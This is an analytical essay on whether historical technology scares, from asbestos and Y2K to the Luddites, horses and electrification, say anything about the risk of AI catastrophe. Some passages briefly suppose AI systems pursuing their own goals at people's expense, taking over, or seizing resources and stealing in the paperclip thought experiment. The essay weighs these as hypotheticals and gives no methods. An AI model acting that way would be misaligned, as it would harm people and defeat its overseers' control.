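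People missed these harms in different ways. Nobody seems to have foreseen what CFCs would do. Manufacturers had been selling them for more than forty years by 1974, when the first signal for action came, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The same volume dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, but Britain did not ban the last forms of it until 1999. Leaded petrol also had critics from the start. Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, argued against it in 1925, but the industry prevailed. The warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol were correct and belong in any count of how technology alarms turn out, but they rarely appear in lists like Miron's or Lewis's.

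Mokyr doesn't think such harms correct themselves. A company has no incentive to repair damage that falls on everyone else, he writes, so regulators or courts have to force it to. Hanson is more optimistic and thinks the makers of AI will find its faults early because they will suffer most from them. Mokyr also points out that a city or country can deal with leaded petrol or asbestos by itself, while damage to the whole planet requires governments to agree. An AI catastrophe would also be planetary, and people would have to agree on a remedy before the damage was done.

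### Harms that people prevented

The usual example of a harm averted is the year-2000 bug. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers might have read 2000 as 1900. The people who best understood the problem raised the alarm and spent more than a decade rewriting software. Governments paid for much of the work, and the United States and Russia cooperated to prevent a glitch in either country's early-warning system from causing a mistaken nuclear launch. Some commentators expected civilization to collapse, but most programmers expected failures in particular systems and knew how to prevent them. When New Year's Day passed quietly, many people decided that the alarm had been a hoax.

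The year 2000 computer problem was probably somewhere between a false alarm and an averted disaster. Many small businesses did almost nothing to prepare and still had little trouble, which suggests that some of the money spent on preparation was wasted, though nobody can test how much. Classifying any alarm as false or averted requires knowing what would have happened if everyone had ignored it, and historians can only estimate that.

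The same uncertainty lets people classify real dangers as panics. Hansen and Tickner found that critics of regulation had listed acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer as scares. In 1996 the research programme Congress set up to study acid rain reported that acid rain had damaged sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir high in the mountains of the eastern United States, and that the damage might spread if pollution did not fall. The ozone layer was also thinning, and the Montreal Protocol slowed the thinning.

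### A count of 88 supposed false alarms

Unlike most people who argue about past alarms, Hansen and Tickner collected a large number of cases and checked them. They searched the literature for health and environmental scares that somebody had called an overreaction, and found 88. For each, they read reviews by international scientific bodies, or by national bodies where no international review existed. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the risk did not exist.

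Four cases passed. They were the American programme of 1976 to vaccinate everyone against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned. The other 84 fell into five groups:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 |
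| An alarm, but no government action | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The headline figure of four false alarms in 88 makes the warnings look more reliable than they were. The eleven alarms without government action include the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children. Counting all eleven as false alarms, which is unduly harsh in some cases, gives 15 false alarms and 28 true ones. Counting all 32 unsettled cases as false too gives 47 false alarms, and the 28 true ones are then 37 percent of the combined 75.

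Even that would be a surprisingly high share, because the 88 cases came from people who were trying to show that such fears are groundless. However, *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox 2007), a reply to an earlier version of the study, objected that the study's criteria were questionable and that it labelled highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm. The study also appeared as a chapter in a book about the consequences of ignoring warnings. A sceptical reader could reclassify many of the cases and would still have trouble concluding that nearly all the alarms were false. But none of the 88 was a warning of human extinction, and several had little to do with technology, so the count refutes the claim that nearly all alarms are false without giving a base rate for AI catastrophe.

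### The coffeepocalypse

Scott Alexander objects to how people choose their examples. He was responding to critics of AI safety who had pointed out that people once feared coffee. Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent AI researchers to reject the fear of extinction, has made the same comparison. Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and said he could not understand why anyone found it convincing. He argued that everybody already knows that some fears have come to nothing and that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, so a listener learns almost nothing from one more example of either.

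Alexander tries to defend the argument by treating the example as a sample. If someone picked one alarm at random from all those in history and it turned out to be false, that would be slight evidence that most are false. But the people who bring up coffee went looking for a false alarm. Alexander compares them to someone who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because Russia has good tanks. A hundred things matter in a war, and each side is bound to be better at some of them, so a partisan can always find one to cite. A listener who knows the fact was chosen this way should hardly change their mind.

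Alexander realized that people on his own side do the same thing. Stuart Russell, the author of a standard AI textbook, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had once found this story a helpful warning against being certain that superhuman AI is impossible. When he thought about it more, he could not explain why Rutherford's mistake was better evidence than the mistake of someone who opposed coffee.

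Coffee is also a doubtful example of a false alarm. Rulers feared the drink less than the coffee houses, where they thought people would plot against them, and people did plot there. The blogger algon33 makes the same point about other famous panics. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did reduce people's ability to recite long poems from memory. Some of the forecasters were right about what would happen, but their warnings are remembered as foolish because most people today think the gains were worth it. These cases are a reason to be careful about calling old alarms false, but they don't support a warning of extinction.

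### If people warn about everything

A sceptic can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that the causes of past alarms may matter more than their outcomes. If people raise alarms about nearly every new technology, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is, then we would expect an alarm about AI whether or not AI is dangerous.

The best scholarly support for this comes from research on children and the media. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. Radio had spread quickly, from 1.5 million sets in America in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to radio plays, and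 researchers have since compared smartphone and social media use to addiction. Earlier generations worried in similar terms about novels, and Greek philosophers worried about writing.

Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology becomes popular, especially with the young, and people blame it for whatever social change already worries them. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from the beginning, because they have no general theory for applying what they learned about the last technology. Before they can reach a firm conclusion, another technology arrives and people worry about that instead. Evidence has little effect on this process. By 1961 a British study had found that television did not make children more aggressive, but this did little to calm the critics, and an American task force later named violence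 on television as a major contributor to violent behaviour.

Another reason to expect too many warnings is that frightening stories, in Lewis's view, attract larger audiences than happy ones, so commentators compete to tell them. The sociologist Allan Mazur recalls that by the 1980s so many Americans feared chemicals and radiation that cynics spoke of "chemophobia". People may also stop listening after a while. *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* suggests that the public reacted less strongly after 1989 because it was tired of regular front-page warnings. The catalogue comes from the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that thinks most such scares are baseless.

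This is a much better argument than a list of failures because it explains why they occur and predicts more of them. But Orben's cases concern the effects of entertainment and communication on the young, and the people who worried were mostly parents, journalists and politicians. The fear of AI catastrophe began among a small group of researchers and philosophers, years before most people had used a chatbot, so a cycle that starts when a product becomes popular does not explain it well. The cycle fits worries about children and chatbots much better. Orben also doesn't infer that new technologies are harmless. More recently, according to the University of Cambridge, she has argued that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold technology companies to account.

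People can also have reasons to reassure others that are unrelated to whether the danger is real. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists to cast doubt on evidence against their products. If listeners should discount warnings because fear sells newspapers, they should also discount reassurances from people who profit from giving them.

### How much a warning is worth

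How often a warning proves true depends heavily on who gives it. Mazur studied 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* explains that he took them from another researcher's list and chose old cases because experts had since learned more about who was right. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. The sample is small, and Mazur had to judge for himself which warnings were true, but the difference is large.

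An invented example shows why this matters. Of 1,000 new technologies, 10 (1 percent) will cause a catastrophe unless someone stops them. The public is alarmed by 90 percent of the catastrophic technologies and 50 percent of the harmless ones. Experts warn about 60 percent of the catastrophic technologies and 2 percent of the harmless ones. In the last row of the table, experts warn about 10 percent of the harmless ones instead of 2 percent.

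| Illustrative case | Warnings about catastrophic technologies | Warnings about harmless technologies | Chance of catastrophe, given a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public alarm | 9 of 10 | 495 of 990 | 1.8 percent |
| Expert warning | 6 of 10 | about 20 of 990 | 23 percent |
| Expert warning, less careful experts | 6 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 5.7 percent |

In the first row, more than 98 percent of the alarms are false, and a historian of this imaginary world would be right to say that people often panic about harmless technologies. Yet a technology that has caused public alarm still carries nearly twice the average risk. In the second row, more than three quarters of the warnings are false, but the remaining 23 percent risk would justify very strong precautions. The share of past warnings that were false is therefore a poor guide to whether one can ignore the next.

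These numbers are all made up, and a sceptic can fairly dispute them. Nobody knows that 1 percent of technologies are catastrophic, and no technology has yet caused human extinction. If the true figure were one in a thousand, the same expert warning would leave a risk of about 3 percent. It is also unclear what counts as an expert warning. A field with thousands of researchers will nearly always contain a few who are alarmed, so a fair test would need to set a threshold, such as a third of the leading researchers, and apply it to past technologies too. People who know how to build AI systems may also have no special knowledge of how societies will respond to them, and Krugman misjudged the internet despite his expertise in economics.

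But a history of false alarms is not evidence of safety, whatever numbers the example uses. If people warned equally often about harmless and catastrophic technologies, a warning would carry no information and the risk would stay at 1 percent. It could fall below that only if people were more likely to warn about harmless technologies than about catastrophic ones, and nothing in the record suggests that they are. The rarity of catastrophes may be a good reason to start from a low figure, but a harmless technology supports that figure equally whether or not anyone feared it.

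### What an unbiased record would need

To replace the invented numbers with real ones, a researcher would have to start with a list of technologies rather than alarms. The list could come from an existing history of invention or from patents, as long as its compiler ignored which inventions had frightened people or done harm. Otherwise it would leave out the technologies that nobody warned about, both harmless and harmful. Mazur's study, which began with controversies, and Hansen and Tickner's, which began with accusations of overreaction, both leave them out. Such studies can estimate how many warnings come true, but not how often harmless technologies attract warnings, and without that rate nobody can work out how much a warning should raise the estimated probability of harm.

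For each technology, the researcher would then look for everything that people predicted at the time, including reassurances. The researcher would record the exact wording, which matters, as the warning of 1946 shows, along with the size of the predicted harm, any deadline or condition, and the forecaster's expertise and interests. Remarks like Ballmer's would go in a separate column for people who underestimated a technology. Other people, preferably without having read the forecasts, would judge the outcomes after enough time had passed. Asbestos can take forty years to cause cancer, so a verdict after ten would have been too early. The judges would need "averted" and "not yet known" as possible answers, as well as "true" and "false".

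There seems to be no dataset of how often experts warned about technologies that proved harmful and about those that proved harmless. Building one would take a lot of work, but it would settle much of the argument over whether people worry too much or too little about ordinary harms. For extinction, researchers could count how often experts have warned that a harmless technology would end the human race, which might well be almost never. But they could not measure how often experts warn of a technology that does end it, because no technology has done so.

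## Does the failure of Luddite fears bear on catastrophe?

Economists have argued for some 250 years about whether machines will leave people without work. They know that the earlier scares did not end in mass unemployment, and they have a theory of why.

### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were skilled textile workers, mostly in the Midlands and north of England, who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. They had no general objection to technology, according to *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004). In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began, stocking makers complained that employers were using wide frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings, and were hiring people who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship the law required. They wanted their old wages and piece rates back. In Yorkshire, however, the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, faced a machine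 that replaced most of their skill.

The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that the Luddites also petitioned and held public protests. The authorities responded by sending troops and, in January 1813, hanging 17 people at York. The movement faded as the government lifted wartime limits on trade, food became cheaper and some employers made concessions. Binfield concludes that machinery was never the main cause of the anger.

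The phrase "Luddite fallacy" therefore implies that these workers had a theory about the whole economy, but few of them seem to have held one. They feared for the pay and standing of their own trades, and many were right to.

### Why the work has not run out

Economists also call the mistake the "lump of labour fallacy", because it treats the amount of work as fixed. But a machine that saves labour usually makes something cheaper. Customers then buy more of it, or spend the savings on other things, which someone has to produce.

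Suppose that 100 people make stockings. Each makes 10 pairs a week and earns £10, so a pair costs £1. A new frame lets each person make 40 pairs a week. For simplicity, the frame costs nothing, wages stay the same, and competition pushes the price down to 25p. Customers then buy twice as many pairs.

| | Before the frame | After the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs sold each week | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Price of a pair | £1 | 25p |
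| Stocking makers employed | 100 | 50 |
| Weekly spending on stockings | £1,000 | £500 |
| Money left for other things | £0 | £500 |
| Jobs at £10 a week which that money can pay for | 0 | 50 |

Half the stocking makers lose their jobs, but their customers have an extra £500 to spend on, say, furniture and meals, which is enough to employ 50 people. If sales had risen sixfold, the stocking trade itself would have needed 150 workers.

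Something similar happened in cotton. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours by hand in the early 1700s but about 300 hours by 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Cheap yarn raised the demand for weavers, and thousands of former spinners became handloom weavers, who were well paid at first.

New kinds of work also appear. Factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and later inventions created industries that nobody had planned for. Mokyr told Aventine that his grandmother would have had no idea in 1910 what a video game designer was.

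The stocking example leaves out that the people who lose their jobs may not be able to make furniture, or may live too far from the new jobs. It also assumes that people do the work the £500 pays for. If £400 of it went on things that machines produced unaided, the rest would pay for only 10 jobs, and the other 40 people would have to compete for them by accepting lower pay.

### The workers who lost

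*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015), the standard history of these fears, found no evidence of large-scale technological unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. Workers at the time complained of long hours in grim factories, which would be surprising if work had been scarce.

Mokyr and colleagues cite an estimate that real wages in Britain hardly rose before 1815 and were still less than 30 percent above their 1780s level by the mid-1850s. By many estimates, pay took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect productivity growth. Mokyr and colleagues rightly say that the ruin of the handloom weavers was mostly confined to one generation, and that the weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators, but this did little to help the weavers themselves.

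In Acemoglu and Johnson's starker account, the weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and factories eventually replaced several hundred thousand weavers with a smaller number of worse-paid machine minders. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises pay only if workers can bargain for a share of the gains and either other work expands fast enough or new tasks appear. New tasks were not widespread until after about 1850, and British workers had neither the vote nor the legal right to bargain together.

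The Economist's *Mass unemployment induced by AI would be unprecedented*, published in May 2026, attributes less of the hardship to machines. Wages grew no more slowly in those decades than in the half-century before, and the article blames expensive food on war and grain tariffs. It adds that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since an average can hold steady while one large trade collapses. War had also cut the weavers off from foreign customers, so the power loom was probably not the only cause of their troubles. The Luddite fear that proved wrong was the fear of lasting, general unemployment.

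### Ricardo, Keynes and the 1960s

Ricardo had once accepted the reassuring argument. In the chapter he added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, he sets it out with stockings and the same proportions as in the table, then explains what he had missed. He imagines an employer who has £13,000 a year for wages and puts half the workers to building a machine. The other half produce only £7,500 worth of food and other necessities, instead of £15,000. After the employer takes the usual £2,000 profit, £5,500 is left for the next year's wages. The employer is no poorer but can hire fewer than half as many people.

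Ricardo did not think this was inevitable or permanent. He expected cheaper goods to let employers save more and hire again, and he opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad. He was confident partly because machines needed people to run them. But in a letter of the same year, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, there would be no demand for labour.

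Keynes often appears in lists of people who feared the machines, because his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) made the term "technological unemployment" famous. He used it to describe people finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. But he called this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", and predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher. He thought the lasting problem would be what to do with the free time, and suggested a fifteen-hour week. He overestimated how far hours would fall, although Mokyr and colleagues report that annual hours per worker in rich countries halved between 1870 and 1998. Economists have since used his term in different senses (Küsters and Schneider, *What is Technological Unemployment*, 2025), so a claim that it has "never happened" needs a definition.

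Others were gloomier than Keynes. In 1935 Ewan Clague, who later headed the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, expected machines to go on displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader who thought that within thirty years as little as 2 percent of the world's workforce might be enough to produce everything people needed. Most of the world's adults were still working in 2025.

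The American automation scare of the 1960s is the best documented. Unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961, as Conversable Economist's *Automation and job loss* (2014) recounts, and labour experts told *Time* that automation was largely to blame. In 1964 Congress set up a commission to investigate. By the time it reported, in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent. The commissioners concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". They found that weak demand had caused the general rise in unemployment, while technology had decided which workers and towns suffered.

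The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress did not expect the economy to look after everyone unaided. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), recommended a guaranteed minimum income and public jobs for people who could find no others. Coal mining had lost 46 percent of its jobs in seven years, and Appalachia had not recovered. Still, the country as a whole coped well. The Economist reports that in the mid-twentieth century jobs at times shifted between industries or occupations more than twice as fast as they do now, and many people remember those years as a time of rising wages.

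### The horses

Horses are the most awkward case for economists, because machines did replace their labour for good. The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, whose labour had seemed safe through decades of invention. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. By 1960 cars and tractors had reduced it to about three million.

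Until the internal combustion engine arrived, horses benefited from new technology much as people did. An economist who posts on LessWrong as tim h gives examples in *Learning more from horse employment history*. A horse could pull fifty times as much on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport increased freight enough to sustain the demand for horses. The railway from Liverpool to Manchester cut the number of daily coaches between them from 29 to one within about three years, but it also brought goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them the last few miles. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. An observer in 1900 could have cited a century of evidence for dismissing the fear of horse unemployment as a fallacy.

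Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, objected in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* to Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth's claim that most workers would still have useful tasks, even alongside very capable robots. He replaced "workers" with "horses" and noted that the sentence would have sounded just as sensible a century earlier. He suggested that people had been safe so far because every earlier machine replaced muscles or fingers but needed a human brain to steer it, and that computers are beginning to replace the brain.

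Mokyr and colleagues had based their conclusion on comparative advantage, the principle that output is highest when each worker does the tasks at which they are least bad compared with the alternatives. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that a worker can earn enough to live on. In tim h's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough five acres or move 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but in the time it takes to plough an acre it could move 10 ton-miles, while the horse could move only 5. The owner therefore gains by having the horse plough an acre and using the time saved to haul 10 more ton-miles with the tractor. But if those 10 ton-miles earn a dollar and the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the owner does better without the horse. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in Greenspun (2008), *Will smarter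 computers replace humans?*, wrote that there was always a wage at which England's horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

In the discussion under his post, tim h came to see a weakness in the comparison with horses. Tractors made feed cheaper, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, so a horse could earn less and still be worth keeping. The costs of stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time probably did not fall. AI might make nearly everything people need cheaper, so that even a low wage could buy a decent life. But it might not make land or housing cheaper, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

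### The economists' reply

Most economists still rejected Leontief's analogy in 2016, when the New York Times column *Jobs threatened by machines* discussed it, and they have good reasons. One is that people can do many kinds of work. Tractors displaced farmers as well as horses. Farming's share of American employment fell from 20 to 6 percent between 1930 and 1960, according to *What steam power and generative AI have in common*. Most of the people who left farming found other jobs, but there was almost no other work for the horses.

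In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) argues that people would share the fate of horses only if every dollar were spent on things that no human had helped to make, ship, sell or maintain. So far, as automation has made factory goods cheaper, Americans have spent more on health care, education and restaurants, where a larger share of the price goes to workers. He calculates that if AI took over 85 percent of the economy, and workers received 30 percent of what people spent on the rest, labour would still earn 4.5 percent of all income.

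That sum is less comforting than it looks because it assumes that the last 15 percent survives, which is the point in dispute. And if workers had started with 60 percent of income, the economy would need to grow about thirteenfold before their total pay recovered. Albrecht takes seriously an argument by another economist, Philip Trammell, that AI could keep inventing new products until human services lost most of their share, as the original Coca-Cola lost ground to dozens of newer drinks. He also concedes that employers would use only AI if it were cheaper than human labour and a perfect substitute for it, but he doubts that it will become a perfect substitute.

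Brynjolfsson and McAfee rely less on wages. They argue that people want to deal with other people and, unlike horses, can own shares, vote for a dividend from the robots' output, and revolt if they don't get one. Leontief had already remarked that horses with a vote might have got the necessary money out of Congress. These differences are important, but assets help only the people who own them, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the finding that the poorer half of any society owns little more than 5 percent of its wealth. Their argument also shifts from whether people will keep their jobs to whether they could live well without them.

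The reassuring result about employment therefore requires that there continue to be enough tasks in which a person is worth what it costs to feed, house and equip them. This condition has held for every technology since the spinning machine, because each replaced only some of what people can do. Mokyr and colleagues wrote that machines that could reason, see and make quick decisions made it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different, although they judged permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely.

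### The labour market in 2026

In the spring of 2026 there was no sign of mass unemployment. According to The Economist, the share of working-age people with a job in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was at a record high, and unemployment was about 5 percent. America employed more people than ever in industries heavily exposed to AI, such as law. Yet nearly one in five American workers thought AI or automation was likely to replace them, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent.

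The trouble was mostly among people looking for a first job. Another article in the magazine, *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), described a shortage of openings for graduates, especially programmers. AI may have worsened the shortage, but it can't have started it, because American graduates were already struggling before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Total employment is also a poor measure of such harm. If a firm stops hiring beginners but lays off nobody, its staff shrinks slowly, and the people it never hired don't count as having lost a job.

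Researchers can attribute effects to AI with more confidence when they study single tasks. Albrecht cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.8 percent faster, and a study in which customer-support staff with AI resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Neither result shows whether employers will want more workers or fewer. High employment doesn't show that AI creates jobs either, because many other things affect employment.

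The Economist suggests watching for output per person in America growing faster than 2.5 percent a year while real wages stay weak and profits jump, and for many industries shedding workers at once. It expects the damage to show up in a recession, when firms make the cuts they have been putting off. AI systems improved a great deal later in 2026, so figures from that spring are weak evidence of how the newest systems will affect employment.

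### From jobs to catastrophe

AI could cause a catastrophe even if the economists are right about jobs and employers still want people in 2050. When a machine replaces a worker, prices fall, customers have money to spare, and firms can profit by finding the worker something else to do, without anyone having to plan it. No such process would restrain an AI system that pursued its own goals at people's expense, or a terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen, and either could kill a great many people.

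The people who dealt with the automation scare of the 1960s distinguished unemployment from catastrophe. In his introduction to the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, its chairman, Howard Bowen, listed several fears that technology had raised, including unemployment and annihilation by "the bomb". Unemployment had fallen by then, but that was no evidence that nuclear war had become less likely.

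The record on jobs bears on one slower route to catastrophe, in which people gradually lose control because their work is no longer needed. Workers have some power over their employers because they can withhold valuable work, and they will keep some of that power as long as they are worth hiring. But this protection lasts only while the condition about tasks holds. If it fails, people must rely on their property and their votes, which protect them only while whoever holds power respects the law. A permanent loss of human control would end that protection too, so the reply that works fairly well against fears of unemployment can't simply be reused against fears of catastrophe.

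That leaves a general distrust of anyone who says that this time is different. Timothy Taylor, the economist who writes Conversable Economist, admits that nobody can prove such claims false but is "highly wary" of them because they have so often sounded plausible and then turned out wrong. Summarizing their paper for LSE, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth likewise conclude that predictions of calamity have largely failed, though those predictions concerned economic calamities. Krugman (2026), in *The Economics of Technological Change*, more carefully says that the history gives context for AI but can't show what will happen next.

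How far this distrust should extend to predictions of extinction depends on why the earlier forecasters were wrong. They saw the jobs that machines would destroy but failed to imagine the ones that would replace them. People who fear an AI catastrophe don't assume a fixed amount of work, so they aren't making that mistake. They could be making a similar one, as Cowen suspects, if they picture the danger in detail and overlook the defences that people would build against it. But those defences would have to be ready before the catastrophe, whereas the new jobs for the weavers' families came a generation late.

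## What do steam, electricity and computing predict about AI?

People who think there will be time to build defences against dangerous AI often point to steam, electricity and computing, which economists call general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who set out the idea in 1995, stressed that such a technology opens up opportunities and seldom provides a finished solution. An electric motor by itself saved a factory owner some energy, but it was worth far more once engineers had designed machines and buildings to suit it. The full benefits are delayed because somebody has to do that designing and pay for the new buildings.

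Economists call a technology "general purpose" if it has many uses, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They have applied these criteria to waterwheels, lasers and even the factory system. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worry that history may not have been long enough for so many revolutions. AI easily meets the criteria, but so do lasers and electricity, which have little else in common.

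### Forty years of waiting

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet the economic historian Paul David reported in a 1990 paper that in 1899 only about 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. The change to a separate motor on each machine took from 1880 to 1930, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Until the 1920s many factories used "group drive", in which one motor turned a shaft for a group of machines. Owners often just added the motors to their existing equipment.

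According to David and Wright, "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor, let builders put up lighter, single-storey factories, since the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. It also let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the others. But it generally required a new factory, and replacing one that still worked seldom paid. Power from central stations became much cheaper only from about the time of the First World War. Electricity's share of the power in American manufacturing then rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

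For some thirty years before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 percent a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. David and Wright attribute only part of the increase to electricity. The war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before, which gave employers another strong reason to reorganise. Because the forty-year delay had causes peculiar to its time, it is not a good reason to expect AI to take as long.

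Computers seemed to follow a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3 percent from 1950 to 1972. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argued that the computer, like the electric motor, needed new skills, laws, organisations and habits, that these typically take decades, and that the effects on the economy may even be bad during the change. The mathematical model of such technologies in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* also allows output to fall at first, while firms invest in what the new technology requires.

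Productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, but Krugman points out that this boom faded disappointingly early, and that the great boom after the Second World War didn't depend on radical new technologies. Electrification is so only one of several precedents, and the others fit the pattern less well.

### From slow spread to safety

None of this was about human extinction. Slow productivity growth is an argument against catastrophe only if delay protects people. If decades pass between an invention and its wide use, its early failures hurt relatively few people, and there is time to write rules and build defences before much more is at stake.

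American steamboats are a fairly good example. Robert Fulton began regular service in 1807. Boilers kept exploding, and Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a much stricter one in 1852. Passengers died throughout those 45 years, but the industry was small enough and the accidents local enough that the country could learn from them.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the fullest recent version of the argument. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it and its large effects on society will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as the language models behind chatbots, from developing products, deciding to use them, and spreading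 that use through society. In their view, something slows every stage.

One obstacle is that developers can't learn quickly where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people. Hospitals also have good reason to be cautious. One tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

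Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to protect people from an AI that pursues the wrong goal. In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes all the world's resources to make more. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system the chance. If a robot broke traffic laws or tried to steal when sent to a shop for paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. They also expect careless companies to do worse in the market. Waymo, which they describe as the most cautious of four companies developing self-driving cars, has done best, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence.

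### Where the economists agree

Narayanan and Kapoor agree almost entirely with the economists about the speed of change. Hanson also expects gradual change and thinks firms will test their AIs because they pay for failures. Cowen's "human bottlenecks" are much the same as the limits on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The IMF (2025) has published a similar warning against extreme predictions about technology, based on economics and history.

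But Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on particular obstacles, and one can check whether these still hold. They don't argue that AI must be safe because earlier alarms were false. They are also less optimistic about the benefits. They expect AI to worsen inequality and threaten democracy if governments are passive, and they want regulation in each industry where AI could do harm. Cochrane, who was glad that nobody had directed the development of the steam engine, would probably not support such regulation.

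"AI as Normal Technology" leaves military AI out of its analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. This is a large omission in an argument about catastrophe, though it is reasonable in an essay about the economy.

### A bet on world output

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, have bet on how quickly AI will affect the economy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan says he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet and take decades "to work its ultimate magic". Karnofsky suspects it will change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether for good or ill.

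In a bet with Caplan, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation, and Caplan is the judge. To quadruple in twenty years, output would have to grow about 7.2 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, it would reach only 1.8 times its starting level. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period of human history.

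At these stakes, Karnofsky makes money on average if the chance of such an upheaval is more than one in six. Caplan could therefore put the chance at 15 percent, which is still substantial, and expect to make money.

The bet is a poor test of AI catastrophe. AI could make the world four times richer without harming anyone, and a pandemic that killed a billion people might not halve world output. The bet is also void if either man dies before it is settled. And Caplan has agreed to count anything that AIs produce for their own purposes, so a world in which they had taken over and were producing a great deal might qualify as a feast.

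### How fast is AI spreading?

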